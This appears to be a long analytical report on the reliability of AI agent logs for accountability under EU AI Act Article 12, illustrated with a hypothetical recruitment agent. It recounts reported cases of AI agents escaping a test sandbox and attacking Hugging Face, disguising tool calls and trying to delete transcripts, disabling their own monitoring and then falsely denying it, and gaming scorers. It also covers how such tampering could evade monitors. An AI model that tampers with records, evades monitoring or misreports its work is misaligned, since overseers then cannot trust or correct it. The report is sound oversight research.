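| 09:14:10 | Access system confirms that the recruiter may cancel rejections for this post | That person had valid authority at the time |
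| 11:32:40 | Recruiter opens the application and the score | The recruiter had the information needed to judge the case |
| 17:00:00 | Harness finds no cancellation and sends the email | The rejection had not gone out before then |

The 11:32 entry is evidence that a recruiter actually reviewed the application. The ability to intervene is separate, because a recruiter who never opened the application could still have cancelled the rejection.

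These entries also don't prove that the cancel function worked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing such claims about software-writing agents with a real action. The person meant to be accountable tries to reject the action, stop it and reverse it, using the permissions they actually have. The tester records the point after which intervention has no effect. The haulage company could run this test on a dummy application and keep the result alongside the log.

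A recorded approval may reveal little about how well someone reviewed the decision. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that the decision records in his framework are not enough to distinguish substantive human intervention from ceremonial intervention. Timing sometimes helps. A recruiter who approves 200 rejections in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each, too little to read the applications, but a slower recruiter may not have read them either.

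The log must also identify the recruiter. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a logging tool partly to comply with Article 12. The tool tracked which customer organisation used the AI system, but not which individual oversaw it. With a log like that, an investigator would know that somebody at the haulage company had approved the rejection, but not whether that person had the authority to.

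### Handovers and the owner of the decision

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes a broader complaint about current logs. It argues that many serious failures arise when people and AI systems divide work between them, rather than in a single output. Logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss these failures, and the paper calls the missing information the "interaction-trace gap". It proposes a minimum record with six kinds of information, which might look like this at the haulage company:

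- **Authority transitions:** a recruiter hands the first selection to the agent.
- **Declared and observed role:** the company describes the agent as advisory, but it sends rejections itself.
- **Oversight checkpoints:** the harness holds a rejection until 17:00.
- **Repair episodes:** a recruiter corrects an employment date that the agent misread.
- **Grounding signals:** the log links the stated lack of payroll experience to the relevant part of the application.
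- **Final decision ownership:** a named recruiter is answerable for the rejection.

The paper illustrates the schema with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. A perfect transcript would show what the chatbot told the customer, but not who at the airline was responsible for checking its answers. These examples explain why the fields could be useful, but they do not test whether investigators who have them reach better findings.

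A log also needs separate fields for a decision's owner and its reviewer. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a record for code-writing agents in which the accountable owner is a mandatory field and the human reviewers are optional. A company could therefore produce a valid record that names someone as accountable for a change that no human reviewed.

The agent's observed role may matter most to the applicant. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, distinguishes between an AI that makes a recommendation for a human to carry out and one that selects and executes the legally important step itself. It suggests that the same log could inform both an inquiry into the deployer and the explanation owed under Article 86. That article entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main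 elements of the decision.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, notes that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, some sixteen months before the logging duty. Applicant 4417 might therefore have a right to an explanation before the Act requires anyone to keep the record that would support it. The scope of that right in the meantime is uncertain, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk have also been postponed.

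### When several agents share a decision

The recruitment agent would be harder to investigate if its provider split the work among several agents. Suppose one agent extracts facts from each application, a second scores them, and a third, the orchestrator, assigns the tasks and sends the email. If the first agent overlooks a payroll job on page two, the second will score incomplete information. Even if every agent's log were accurate, no single entry would contain the whole decision.

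Solozobov calls this decision diffusion and describes two related problems. The evidence is fragmented because each agent keeps its own records in its own format, with no shared identifier for the decision. Responsibility is ambiguous because the orchestrator has nominal authority but little information about how the other agents reached their results.

Solozobov lists six properties of a good decision record, such as its context, its logic and any human override, and counts how many each type of system provides without additional logging. Rule-based systems provide five, while systems of agents that delegate to one another provide none. These counts are one author's analytical ratings, not measurements. They also exclude simpler agents with fixed tools, so the original recruitment agent would probably do better.

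Solozobov would have each agent record the task it received, the limits of its authority, any tasks it passed on and its output, with identifiers that link these records. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) includes a field for recording which systems contributed to a decision and how their outputs were combined. But Solozobov acknowledges that a company cannot force a commercial model supplier to provide such records, and he has not tested his extensions for agents in practice.

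*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes this problem in a working system. Guda and colleagues deployed agents to check the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons, but they found that no agent framework natively produced a record of each decision that could support a statement of those reasons. They had to build additional software to reconstruct them.

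Internal audit uncovered some of the failures. For instance, tool calls were logged, but nobody could trace the logs to the corresponding cases. In another failure, the agents relied on an outdated policy and demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. A log could accurately record that an agent had consulted this policy without showing that the policy was no longer in force, which is the kind of missing relation Janssen describes.

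Guda and colleagues responded by attaching a case number to every tool call and recording the messages between agents, so an auditor could retrieve the full chain of tool calls for a case from its number alone. Their reference design also checks the evidence before finalising a decision and sends the case to a human if anything is missing.

The finding comes from a single deployment, described by the people who built it. Article 12 probably did not apply to this US product, and the US rule on reasons is more demanding than Article 12, so a log that falls short of the US rule could still satisfy the Act.

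Even a fully connected record may not show which step caused an outcome. A log lists what happened, but a claim about cause also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Mahale demonstrates this with a simulated chain of four steps, two of which have no effect on the result. The other two are a retrieval, which looks up a value, and a later tool call, which follows that value nine times out of ten.

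One method reruns the chain from each step with fresh random choices and selects the last step that still makes a measurable difference, which was the tool call in all 60 simulated runs. Another method changes one step, keeps the original random choices for the later steps, and selects the step with the largest effect, which was the retrieval in 52 of the 60 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the first method finds where the outcome became inevitable and the second finds the step whose own action made the difference.

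The second method requires a log that records the system's random choices, and none of the four recruitment entries includes them. However, the simulated chain is much simpler than a real agent, and Mahale did not run the planned experiment on a live system.

### Does Article 12 require any of this?

A provider could object that Article 12 prescribes no data model. Mahale found that the Commission's request to the European standards bodies doesn't prescribe one either. Its 32-word specification for logging only requires them to cover all the elements of Article 12.

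Janssen largely accepts the objection. He does not claim that Article 12 requires legal categories or any particular schema, and he would accept any format that records equivalent information. He bases his legal argument instead on Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A log that satisfies Article 12 may still be useless as evidence that a recruiter could have intervened. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes ways to record who authorised an agent, and it also states that no regulation mandates them.

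*Interaction-Trace Gap* takes the stronger position that ordinary system-level logs are "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work shared between humans and AI, although it presents this as a technical interpretation of Article 12. Janssen's position is easier to defend because Article 12 does not mention handovers or decision owners.

Providers can also object to the work required. Guda and colleagues had to change every tool's interface to accept a case number. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* would have to alter its login system and its logging to identify individual overseers. Solozobov's framework allows full records for some decisions and lighter ones for the rest, but that would not help applicant 4417 if the company had kept only a light record of that rejection.

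Janssen answers the concern about volume by arguing that more logging has diminishing value if the new entries still lack categories and relations. A case number and a hold's expiry time take up almost no storage and may help an investigator more than thousands of further entries about the software's internal workings.

Privacy is a harder problem because some of the most useful entries are about people. A log that shows when each recruiter opened each application also lets the company monitor its recruiters, and data protection law limits what the company may keep. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends restricting access by role and extracting only the minimum evidence a dispute requires, and it rejects retaining everything. The haulage company could, for example, keep the recruiter's role and permissions in the main log and store the name separately, where only an investigator could look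 it up.

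## What have AI incidents shown about the reliability of logs?

An agent can influence the record of its own actions in several ways:

- It writes some of the entries. The recruitment agent's model, for example, produces the reason beside each score.
- It chooses its actions, and the harness logs only the kinds of action that its developer anticipated. If the harness logs emails but not calendar invitations, the agent could invite an applicant to an interview without leaving an entry.
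- It may have write access to the stored log, and could then change or delete entries.
- It may change logging or monitoring settings during ordinary work. A software-writing agent that updates the recruitment agent could remove the logging function along with other old code.

A false reason, as in the payroll example, doesn't affect the log's integrity or completeness. The log becomes incomplete when the harness doesn't recognise an action or when an agent removes a logging function. An agent with write access can destroy both the log's integrity and its completeness.

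Incidents in 2026 provided examples of each kind, mostly with general-purpose agents that Article 12 probably does not cover.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI internally tested how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

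The test gave each agent a program to attack through one specified weakness. To prove success, the agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's developers estimate that agents cannot get the flag through the specified weakness in about 30–40% of the programs. Agents given these impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass.

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

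OpenAI kept a transcript of each agent's run, an event log that includes the model's reasoning text as well as its actions. The agents had read the paper that describes the test and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up this check, but expecting it gave the agents a reason to alter their transcripts. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed clear interest in doing so, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

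In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the scorer, not people. A developer that uses a log to score or reward an agent may therefore give the agent a reason to change the log, even outside hacking tests.

### Which records did METR receive?

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so OpenAI supplied datasets at their request.

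| Record from OpenAI | How OpenAI selected it | Size | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the main message board | OpenAI copied the storage area on 20 July | About 1.2 million entries, which made up over 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated elsewhere, and had gained administrator's rights by 19 July |
| First set of transcripts | Search for known signs of the intrusion | About 285 | Could miss agents whose activity lacked those signs |
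| Wider set of transcripts, overlapping with the first | Search for agents that had used the main board | 1,196 | Most lacked some activity, and individual actions had no timestamps |

METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total. It received the wider set only on its third visit, after pointing out gaps in the earlier data. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

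METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR, an outside investigator, therefore relied mainly on records from the company it was investigating. It also could not question the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated the model. Like the investigator of a rejection by screener-3.2, METR had to work mostly from what the earlier runs had left behind.

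### What a second record made possible

The message board and the transcripts recorded many of the same events, so METR could check one against the other. It searched the transcripts for the action that had written each of 100 randomly sampled messages. From the results, it estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

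This is good evidence that the dataset was nearly complete for the message board, but weaker evidence that it was complete for other activity, because a sample of board messages would miss any agent that never posted there. METR knew that agents had also exchanged files through outside services, but its searches suggested that only a small minority of the relevant messages went through them.

The comparison also helped to establish who wrote each message. Agents could post on the board under any name, and one reported that it had accidentally posted as another. At least 19 agents later published keys for digital signatures, which let others check that messages came from the holder of the same key. With the wider set of transcripts, METR could trace almost any message to the run that produced it, so it did not have to rely on the names or signatures.

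Some evidence also came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's forensics team reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs, and METR relied on timelines from both companies for some technical details. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, which matches the point in OpenAI's transcripts where agents lost access.

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks something outside the agents probably stopped them, but it does not know what. METR also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, so the order of events is partly an estimate. It checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

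Repairing compromised software can destroy evidence as effectively as tampering can, and OpenAI itself had erased some of the earlier evidence this way. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the same software since before the July test, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. Two days later, OpenAI replaced the affected software with a fresh copy, a sensible repair that also deleted the messages stored there. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

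### False entries and failed deletions

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its dataset, in which an agent had disguised a tool call as something else. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run. The cases METR found were all small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts.

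No agent had to edit a stored entry to achieve this, so protection against later changes would not have helped.

Many agents also sought to remove existing entries, because the transcript showed that they had seen the flag too early. METR saw no agent succeed. Some agents could edit log files inside their own containers, the closed-off environments they ran in, but correctly concluded that these files were not the main record. METR thinks a real scorer would have used the transcripts that OpenAI kept elsewhere.

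According to *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, OpenAI admitted in August that some models in its internal tests had attempted to delete or "modify" the logs of their own activity, but had failed. METR's findings support OpenAI's account for entries that already existed, but contradict it if "modify" also covers making a new entry false, because at least 96 transcripts contained such entries.

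It is also hard to be sure that every deletion failed. METR reasons that there is a large gap between the crude tests it saw and tampering that removes all evidence of itself, so successful tampering would probably have been preceded by attempts of intermediate skill. This is a reasonable argument, but METR lists several facts that weaken it:

- resets of the agents' containers wiped recent parts of their transcripts, and would have wiped signs of successful tampering too;
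- automated searches missed some known cases, including false tool calls by the agent that founded the message board;
- OpenAI reported that agents broke into more of its infrastructure after 13 July, which was outside METR's scope.

METR therefore could not rule out that some agents had succeeded.

### When an AI model reads the log

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, too much for three people to read in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same OpenAI model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

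These analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR checked the agents' work by hand where it could, but the agents' reports came to well over a thousand pages.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under the harmless-sounding title "Draft: CI diagnostics". The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious and its description deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

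METR noticed no case in which an analysis agent lied, but doubts that it would have detected one. Relying on the analysis therefore means assuming that the agent reading the log is honest, as well as the agent that the log describes. Even with a perfectly accurate log, an overseer would still have to trust the analysis agent if the log were too long for people to read.

### Evidence that nobody acted on

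OpenAI had useful evidence before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments and failed to act on others. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The company contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

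The agents did not warn anyone either. METR's search found three to six that considered alerting a human and none that tried, so people had to discover the attack from records and alerts.

OpenAI argues in its technical report that its product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not assess this counterfactual claim. OpenAI also plans to monitor its models' reasoning text more. This could help, since the agents in the July incident wrote openly about tampering and seemed uninterested in hiding their reasoning, though METR is not sure why.

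### Missing traces on public websites

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, had much less to work with than METR. Its team spent 48 hours examining the activity of OpenAI agents on other organisations' websites, using only public data (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). The agents seem to have begun with ordinary research tasks, such as looking up Australian health statistics. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the agents targeted 55 sites and that most of the data they collected was public.

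The investigators established that requests had gone to certain addresses because public archives and website-scanning services had kept copies. Some requests sought files that were not meant for the public. Majid and colleagues found evidence of these attempts but no evidence that they succeeded. Other requests reached unreleased test versions of websites and returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know.

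They could not establish whether the agents had obtained sensitive data. Some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible. One scanning report, for example, was in a private account. The Straits Times mentions a temporary email inbox that deleted itself after 48 hours.

Press accounts made this sound more deliberate than the firm's report did. The Straits Times writes that agents "tried to erase traces of their activity", whereas Majid and colleagues describe the result, writing that some tactics "left records erased or inaccessible". A self-deleting inbox removes evidence even if an agent chose it only because it was free and quick to set up.

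Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that the loss of the traces might have been intentional or might have resulted from constraints imposed during a test. The firm told reporters that it could not determine which, and one of its co-founders said only that a deliberate cover-up was "possible". An investigator lacks the same records in either case, whether or not an agent can intend a cover-up.

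People removed some evidence as well. The report includes a preserved copy of a wiki page on which an agent had asked for help with its research task. A wiki administrator had deleted the original. If nobody had saved a copy, an investigator might have mistaken routine moderation for an agent's attempt to hide its activity.

More complete records may exist. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, a Romanian account of the same Financial Times story, reports Majid's view that OpenAI is the main party with access to the agents' reasoning logs, while the affected organisations hold some records of their own. The gaps in Asymmetric's findings are therefore partly due to the limits of what it could see in 48 hours. OpenAI told AFP that most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research tasks, but an outsider would need OpenAI's transcripts and the websites' server logs to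 check that.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened internal monitoring while doing ordinary software work. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes the company's account of both.

In the first, which OpenAI dates to 3 October, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier received an instruction not to send messages while searching the history of Slack, a workplace chat service, and treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts too.

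OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent assigned to migrate a program removed the program's connection to a monitoring system so that the result would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

According to OpenAI, both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The company suggests the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

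Neither agent is reported to have changed an existing log entry. A system may still record events after an alert is switched off, but people are less likely to look at them in time. Removing a monitoring connection may stop some records from reaching the people or programs that would check them. These actions could affect later oversight much as deleting records would, even though an integrity check on the remaining log would find nothing wrong.

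The false denial matters because people often ask an agent to summarise its own work. A user who trusted that summary would have believed monitoring was still in place. OpenAI must have had other evidence that the statement was false, most likely the changed code.

Monitoring may miss some agent activity even when no agent interferes with it. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports on a METR pilot exercise, published on 22 October, that examined OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. METR estimated that the system could check only about 75–94% of the traffic from internal agents running on models at least as capable as GPT-5.5. The system would not have raised an alert about the remaining 6–25%, whatever the agents did. The estimate does not measure how complete OpenAI's logs are, since a company can log an action without monitoring it.

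### How reassuring are the failed attempts?

METR is somewhat reassured by how much evidence agents leave. In a May report quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), it judged that agents from February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation if the company had actively investigated. But it expected this to become less certain as models improved.

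METR made a similar point in June after GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tests more than any other publicly tested model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that people would notice more serious problems too. But METR warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection.

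Investigators can count only the tampering attempts that left some trace. A fall in the number of known cases could mean that agents tamper less or that they do it better, and investigators may not be able to tell which from the logs alone. The July incident is strong evidence that many agents left extensive records of their conduct. Investigators can learn much less from it about agents that leave few records, because a search for suspicious entries is least likely to find them.

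Whether an agent can tamper with its logs depends as much on its access as on its skill. In controlled tests reported in *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), most agents could alter their own traces when given full access to their computer. In the July incident, by contrast, the agents could at first reach only the local log files, while METR worked from transcripts stored elsewhere. OpenAI said its models failed to erase their logs, but that result depended partly on where it kept them. A company that stores the log on the same machine as the agent might not get the same result.

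### Would Article 12 have applied?

None of these incidents would appear to fall under Article 12 even if its duties, which start in December 2027 at the earliest, already applied. The Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing, mainly with a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the exclusion in Article 2(8) probably covers it. The exception for real-world testing seems to fit poorly, because OpenAI had planned an isolated test. GPT-5.6 Sol was already publicly available, but Annex III does not list testing hacking ability as a high-risk use.

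The agents that searched public websites were mostly looking up statistics, possibly as part of another evaluation. Nothing known about those tasks suggests a high-risk use. If an agent had gathered the same data to decide who should receive a public benefit, the use could have been high-risk.

The October cases come closer to falling under Article 12, because the agents seem to have been doing ordinary work, which the exclusion for research and testing may not cover. Repairing and migrating software is still not a high-risk use in itself, but the software being migrated could be a high-risk system.

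Suppose the recruitment agent's provider used a coding agent to move it to a new platform, and the coding agent removed the logging function to match a reference version. Of the two agents, Article 12 would cover only the recruitment agent, which could no longer record events as paragraph 1 requires. The provider would be responsible for that even if the coding agent had said the logging function was still there. If nobody tested the new version, the haulage company might discover the problem only when the next rejected applicant complained and there were no entries to examine.

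## Does a misleading log require a system with intentions?

A coding agent that removes a logging function need not be trying to hide anything. A log can come to mislead in three ways, and only one of them requires an intention:

- **Malfunction:** something breaks, or a developer makes a mistake. For example, the harness crashes before it writes an entry, or a field measures the wrong thing.
- **Selection:** training or scoring rewards behaviour that happens to distort the record, so the behaviour becomes more common.
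- **Intention:** the system, or somebody who built it, distorts the record to make people believe something false.

Selection is the least familiar of these. Suppose the provider of the recruitment agent asks recruiters to rate the agent's stated reasons, then trains the model on the ratings. Recruiters would probably prefer "No experience with payroll software" to "Gap in employment history", because payroll experience is a criterion for the post. Over many rounds of training, the model would cite payroll experience more often, even when the gap had lowered the score. The log would become less accurate even though the recruiters rated honestly and the provider only wanted clear reasons.

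Selection can also make logs misleading in software that doesn't learn. If the provider compares two versions of the harness and keeps the one with fewer error entries, it may keep the one that fails to log its errors.

### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

In *digital evolution*, researchers let small programs copy themselves with random changes, so that the most successful variants spread. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, describes an experiment in which a researcher named Ofria wanted to prevent his programs from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

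Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop replicating whenever they received those inputs. The test measured no replication, so the system kept the programs.

Ofria's measurements accurately showed that these programs did not replicate during the test, but they were misleading as evidence of how the programs would behave elsewhere. Explaining this difference does not require assuming that the programs had beliefs about the test. Among the fast mutants, only those that happened to stop replicating during the test survived to leave descendants.

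### Can something without a mind deceive?

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that this excludes fireflies and butterflies that have simply evolved to mislead their predators or prey. They quote a broader definition from the philosopher Brian Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals*. On his definition, a signal contains misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender systematically sends misinformation and benefits at the receiver's expense.

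Suppose an investigator considers three explanations for applicant 4417's score equally likely: missing payroll experience, a gap in employment, or an unreadable page. The real cause was the gap. If the model's stated reason raises the probability of the payroll explanation from 1/3 to 0.8 and lowers the probability of the gap to 0.1, that reason is misinformation in Skyrms's sense.

What counts as a benefit to a model is less obvious. According to Fallis and Lewis, the benefit requirement is meant to exclude accidents. If the sender benefits, some mechanism, such as selection pressure, reinforces the misleading signal. Reward in training is arguably such a mechanism, so the false reasons that earned high ratings from recruiters could count as deceptive whether or not the model wants anything. If the harness had instead copied a reason from the wrong applicant's file, nothing would reinforce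 the error, and the entry would be misleading but not deceptive.

Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea behind Skyrms's formula but consider the formula too broad. Suppose the log gave the reason as "payroll experience or employment gap". The entry would be true and would raise the probability of the real cause from 1/3 to 1/2. But it would raise the probability of the payroll explanation by just as much, which is enough to make it misinformation under the formula. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects that theories like Skyrms's also classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. An auditor who applied the formula to a log might therefore flag entries that were only vague. The formula is more useful for showing that deception without a mind is a coherent idea than for finding it in practice.

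Some AI researchers define deception as requiring intent, while others don't. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts a signal as deceptive if it induces false beliefs and benefits the system, whether or not the system has anything resembling a mental state. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on claims that AI systems scheme, defines deception as one agent's attempt to mislead another with untrue information.

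An investigator can leave the definition open, but should still find out whether selection produced the false reasons. A random copying fault would spread its errors over all 600 applications and probably produce some reasons that were obviously wrong. Selection favours errors that raters like, so the false reasons would tend to look plausible and be wrong in the same direction.

### Instrument readings and testimony

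A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature because the temperature causes it, whereas testimony is evidence because the listener takes the speaker to be knowledgeable and honest. Grice's philosophy of language paper *Meaning* (1957) draws a related distinction between natural and communicated meaning. Spots that mean measles are a natural sign, so it is contradictory to say that they meant measles but the patient didn't have it. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, but the conductor may be mistaken.

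Grice also compares a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of a man's wife being too familiar with somebody else would make the man suspicious even if Grice had left it in the room by accident. A drawing of the same scene would do so only if the man thought Grice was trying to tell him something, rather than doodling. For Grice, a person communicates something by intending the audience to form a belief partly because they recognize that intention.

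The harness's copy of the score is like the photograph. If the software worked, the entry reads 41 because the model produced 41, regardless of what anyone wanted the reader to believe. The model's stated reason is more like the drawing, because a reader can learn from it why the score was 41 only by taking it as an honest report.

If a language model has no intentions of the kind Grice describes, its stated reason is less reliable than either an instrument reading or ordinary testimony, because no known mechanism makes it match the real cause of the score and no speaker vouches for it. If the old model is still available, an investigator could test the reason by adding a payroll job to the application and scoring it several times. If the score hardly changed, the stated reason was probably false.

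An entry that works like an instrument reading can still mislead if the system controls what the instrument measures. In another of Grice's examples, somebody leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. The handkerchief is real and communicates nothing in Grice's sense, but the detective may still draw the wrong conclusion. An agent could open a policy document and ignore its contents. The harness would correctly record that the agent had opened the file, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it had followed the policy. The disguised tool calls in the July incident also relied on readers trusting what looked like a mechanical record.

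### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars produced accurate test results that misled regulators. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars' software detected emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

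The intention here was Volkswagen's, so there is no need to attribute a purpose to the car. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company admitted to the defeat devices and disclosed a second calibration, a set of engine settings intended to run only during certification testing.

The car and Ofria's programs both detected a test and behaved differently during it, although engineers designed this behaviour in the car and selection produced it in the programs. Nobody could tell from the test results alone whether the change was planned. Evidence of a plan had to come from elsewhere, such as Volkswagen's admission. For an AI system, it might come from the provider's design documents or its instructions to the people who rated the model's outputs.

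The software also did not need to alter the laboratory's instruments or readings. Denying a system access to its log would not prevent this kind of distortion. Regulators began to uncover the software after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions on the road.

### Autopilot in the last second before a crash

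Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, examined sixteen crashes in which Teslas hit first-responder or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022).

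Suppose a crash record had a single field for whether Autopilot was on at the moment of impact. In crashes like these, the field could correctly read "off" even though Autopilot had been driving until a fraction of a second earlier. Anyone who counted only the crashes marked "on" would underestimate Autopilot's involvement, even though nobody had lied. NHTSA did not allege that Tesla had designed the system to disengage in order to change what the record showed. It found that collision warnings sounded in most of the crashes and that automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

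A better-designed field avoids most of the problem. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) includes crashes in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. It also counts attempts to engage the system, even if the system rejected them. Tesla uses a shorter period. It explained, in a statement quoted by InsideEVs, that a crash alert may include whether Autopilot was active at impact, but that Tesla's statistics also count any crash in which Autopilot was deactivated within five seconds before impact.

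The length of this period could affect the count. In 55 of the crashes described in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash followed less than five seconds later. A five-second period might therefore miss some of the other 12.

NHTSA also found that Tesla did not learn of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones. A car cannot transmit its data if it has no mobile connection or if the crash has damaged its antenna. Such damage is a malfunction in the sense used here.

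Nothing in NHTSA's findings suggests that selection played a part. But if a carmaker ranked software versions by how few crashes had the field set to "on", it would favour versions that disengaged earlier, and a harmless flaw in the record could then influence the car's design.

### When is it reasonable to assume that a system is honest?

The honest-system assumption is sensible for many systems. Suppose the haulage company replaced its agent with a program that reads an application and outputs only a number from 0 to 100. The program has no tools and cannot reach the log, and separate software records each number, so the program can influence the record only through its scores. A score may be unfair or mistaken, but the log will still correctly show what score the program gave. An investigator can treat the entry like an instrument reading, and a second writer would add little except protection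 against faults in the logging software.

This defence covers what the program did, but not what people might infer from its record about future cases. In another experiment from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, researchers evolved small neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks scored highly while using little of their sensory input, because food and poison always alternated and a network could succeed by reversing its last answer. A log of those answers would have been accurate, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict how the networks would handle a random order.

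The assumption becomes less safe if a system can access its own log, can take a wider range of actions, or is under pressure to produce a particular result.

A system may have access to the files used to judge it, as well as to the log and its settings. When researchers evolved programs to match target outputs stored in text files, one program deleted the files. The scoring software then gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

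A system with a wider range of actions has more ways to do things that the log doesn't measure. Researchers in another project limited the processor time their evolved programs could use. Some of the programs slept forever, which used no processor time.

Optimisation pressure means something, such as a training reward or a provider's choice between versions, favours results that look good in the record. It matters most when combined with the other two. The recruitment agent already has a fairly wide range of action. If it can also edit its log, and its provider trains it on what the log contains, an investigator has little reason to make the honest-system assumption.

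### What would an intention add?

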